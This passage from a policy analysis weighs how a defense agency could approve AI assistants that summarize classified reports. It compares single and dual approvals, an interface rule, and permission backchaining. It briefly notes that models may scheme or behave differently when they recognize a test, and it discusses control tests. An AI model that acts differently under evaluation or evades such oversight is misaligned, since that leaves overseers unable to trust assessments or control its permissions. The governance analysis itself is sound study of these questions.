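### Separate assessment, one decision

Under the aviation design, the intelligence unit's behaviour team would run the new model on a set of old reports, with its proposed permissions. The team would expect about nine of 3,000 summaries to contain material that the reader should not see. It would report that, without the officers' checks, about three leaks a day would reach analysts. The security team would report separately on accounts, encryption and attempts to break in. The authorizing official would need both reports before signing, and could accept the model but refuse the new permissions.

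The closest published framework is *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, by Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) at the Pentagon's AI office, the research organization MITRE and Johns Hopkins University. They recommend using evidence from safety, security, legal and performance reviews to support one structured argument that a system will achieve its purpose without unacceptable risk.

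Kapusta and colleagues illustrate the present problem with a robot. Penetration testers check its software for familiar weaknesses, and a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Neither group checks whether a doctored image could make the robot move dangerously. Kapusta and colleagues want a new assessment at regular intervals, after major changes and when unexpected risks emerge. But they do not say who should accept the argument or how much risk is tolerable, so an agency could use the framework with one approval or two.

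Aviation also has a rule for how much to repeat after a change. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes DO-330, the standard for software tools that engineers use in certification. A tool keeps its approval if neither it nor its setting changes. If only the setting changes, the applicant must show that the new setting is equivalent. If the tool itself changes, the applicant analyses which parts of the earlier approval still hold and repeats the rest.

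Zietsman recommends applying this principle to the written instructions that govern an AI system, because a document stays fixed while a model's answers vary. Each document would list the events after which someone must check it again. Applying the principle to the model as well is an inference. In the example, both the tool and its setting have changed, so the contractor would have to show which old test results remain valid. The unit would also have to rewrite instructions that depended on an officer reading every summary.

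This design depends heavily on the person who signs. The FAA judges aircraft made by companies, whereas an authorizing official usually works for the organization that wants the system. The FAA's own ground computers are a closer comparison. GAO found missing and overdue assessments of those computers even though the written procedure was sound. A single official can also weigh a poor behavioural result against an urgent mission without anyone outside knowing. An agency could reduce this risk by requiring a written explanation for any system that exceeds its allowed failure rate, as the Pentagon's AI guide already does for serious security weaknesses.

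### A second approval

The military aircraft approach would have a second official make the behavioural decision, perhaps one who reports to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Officer. Neither official could waive the other's approval, and commanders could see any refusal.

Pistillo and Stix recommend something similar for contracts. The Pentagon often buys AI through prototype agreements, which can lead to a larger production contract once an approving official decides that the prototype has met agreed measures of success. Pistillo and Stix would add scheming and control tests to those measures and withhold the production contract from a model that failed. This would work as a second approval at the time of purchase, but it would not cover later replacements of the model unless the contract also required tests for new versions.

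Suppose the security review of the new model takes 20 days and the behavioural review 45, and the contractor will withdraw the old model in 60 days. If both reviews start at once, the unit has its answer on day 45. If the behavioural official waits for the security result, the answer comes on day 65, and the unit has no approved model for five days.

As with military aircraft, each official could also rely on the other. The behavioural official might approve the model because the security plan has officers check every summary. The authorizing official might then remove that check because the behavioural official has approved the model. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but together they leave the summaries unchecked. Two signatures would therefore work better with a written list of what each official assumes about the other's work.

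### An interface rule between existing approvals

An interface rule would leave the present approvals in place and require staff to check every change for its effect on the other track. Before the new model went live, the unit's security staff would have to assess how the extra permissions affect the harm a wrong answer can do, and its performance staff would have to assess whether the model's new behaviour undermines the security plan.

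*Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) recommends a method that would suit this check, though it does not propose an interface rule. An agency tests a model on questions from its own work and works out which permissions the model would need to act on its wrong answers. The agency then removes any of those permissions that the model would not need to act on the right answer.

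In a worked illustration of the method, an analyst with only a Secret clearance asks an assistant to summarize notes from a Top Secret briefing, some of whose lines carry no classification marking. A good assistant would suggest markings for a person to confirm and leave the unmarked lines out of the summary. A bad one might mark them all unclassified and include them. The method would remove two of the ten permissions listed, permission to write markings into the notes and permission to summarize unmarked lines. The assistant could then still give the good answer but not the bad ones. The method finds only errors that the test questions happen to provoke.

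An interface rule can work only if someone learns of the change. The White House's memorandum would help, because it directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Its main purpose is to keep vendors from disabling military systems, and it does not require a behavioural test before approval.

Nuclear experience points to two further weaknesses in an interface rule for AI. Plants that used a safety procedure to screen changes could miss the security effects of short jobs, and AI staff could likewise miss the effects of a rewritten instruction or a week's trial of a new permission. NRC inspectors noticed the problem, so an interface rule for AI would also need inspectors. More fundamentally, an interface rule for the intelligence unit would connect its security authorization to behavioural standards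 that hardly exist for language models, whereas section 73.58 connects two mature sets of requirements.

### Delay and duplicated paperwork

Security authorizations are already slow, and a behavioural review could make them slower. This is a serious objection because holding back a better model can do harm. If officers kept checking every summary, the new model would leak about 0.3 summaries a day instead of one, so every ten days of delay would lead to about seven avoidable leaks.

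However, the unit can approve its two changes separately. It could install the new model after a short test and leave the officers in place, then allow direct sending only after a fuller assessment. Pistillo and Stix also recommend moving gradually from limited permissions to greater ones. To reduce the work further, the unit could follow the FDA's change control plans and agree in advance that a new version with the same permissions may go live if it passes a fixed set of tests.

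Developers also complain of repeated paperwork. Kapusta and colleagues, who favour assurance, describe developers rerunning tests or writing several slightly different reports because separate offices each want their own. A behavioural review could add another office to the list. Kapusta and colleagues propose reusing existing documents as evidence in the single argument. Earlier attempts to share evidence between safety and security partly support this proposal. Both reviewers could use a test showing that the assistant cannot open a certain database, but the security team would learn little about an attacker from the assistant's rate of honest mistakes. Any reduction in paperwork would also depend on both officials accepting the shared argument.

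### Immature tests

Critics can argue that a weak behavioural test is worse than none, because an official who sees a pass may grant permissions they would otherwise have refused. Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test. Pistillo and Stix accept much of this. They know of no evaluation that can guarantee a model is reliable, and they compare their tests to a background check, which looks only for warning signs.

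Some supporters of regulation assume firmer measurements than the tests can provide. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals under which developers would have to show that certain risks stay below set thresholds, as in nuclear safety. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites aviation's DO-178 standard as proof that verifiable numerical thresholds are possible for very complex systems. But DO-178C attaches no failure rate to its software levels, which weakens the comparison.

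A test can still be useful if officials treat a failure as good evidence that something is wrong but do not grant more permissions because of a pass alone. Security officials already treat penetration tests this way, since a failed break-in does not prove that nobody could get in. Ordinary errors are also much easier to measure than scheming. The unit could estimate its assistant's leak rate without a theory of deception by having staff review a few thousand summaries of old reports.

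The Pentagon has moved quickly on behavioural tests when its leaders wanted them. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Chief Digital and AI Officer 90 days to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity" and made them a main criterion for buying models. By contrast, the framework for assessing models under section 1533 is due in June 2027. The benchmarks may or may not be good, but the immaturity of such tests did not stop the department from ordering them.

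### Pressure to field quickly

Military leaders have good reason to want speed, because an opponent that fields better AI first may win battles and kill soldiers whom a slightly flawed American model could have protected. The Department of War's January strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" and calls for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth now treats barriers in authorization and testing as "operational risks."

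This argument depends on comparing two risks, which requires an estimate of each. A commander who knows that direct sending would produce three leaks a day might accept it during a battle but refuse it in peacetime. A behavioural assessment supplies that figure and leaves the choice to the commander. In its memorandum, the White House also asked for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, which commits the administration to some assurance. Basumallik and colleagues note that section 1513 requires the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing security risks, and they expect it to favour speed.

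The pressure affects which design would last. The January strategy creates a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. The board could waive a behavioural requirement that exists only in Pentagon guidance, but not one in an act of Congress. A fixed-length review that fits within the 30 days would also be harder to dismiss as a barrier.

### Opposition to licensing

Opponents of licensing fear that a required assessment would become a government veto over new models, which could slow American companies, favour those that can afford lawyers, and let officials punish firms they dislike. Requiring assessment before release has come close to official policy. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, suggested that future models should be released after they have been proven safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House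 Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

The executive order that followed on 2 June made early government access voluntary and explicitly said that it did not create mandatory licensing, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. The White House adviser David Sacks stressed the same day that the order was not an "FDA for AI", according to *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), an article on the partisan site NewsBusters.

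Others want something closer to a licensing authority. The legal scholar Sunstein (2026) proposes a new agency in *The AI Regulatory Commission* and cites the NRC as one model. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends a scale of AI hazards based on the categories for nuclear facilities, and independent examiners inside AI companies, as at nuclear plants. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, so it would grade dangers from hostile users together with dangers from the model itself.

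None of the four designs requires such an agency. They apply to what the government runs on its own networks, where it already refuses systems on security grounds. A contractor whose model failed the intelligence unit's assessment could still sell it to everyone else. The line between government purchasing and general regulation is less clear for a customer as large as the Pentagon, which can change what companies build for other buyers. Vincent describes the Banks-Gillibrand bill as a way to use that purchasing power to enforce safety standards before Congress passes wider rules. Opponents of licensing could therefore reasonably ask that behavioural requirements apply to a particular use, such as sending classified summaries, and not to the model in general.
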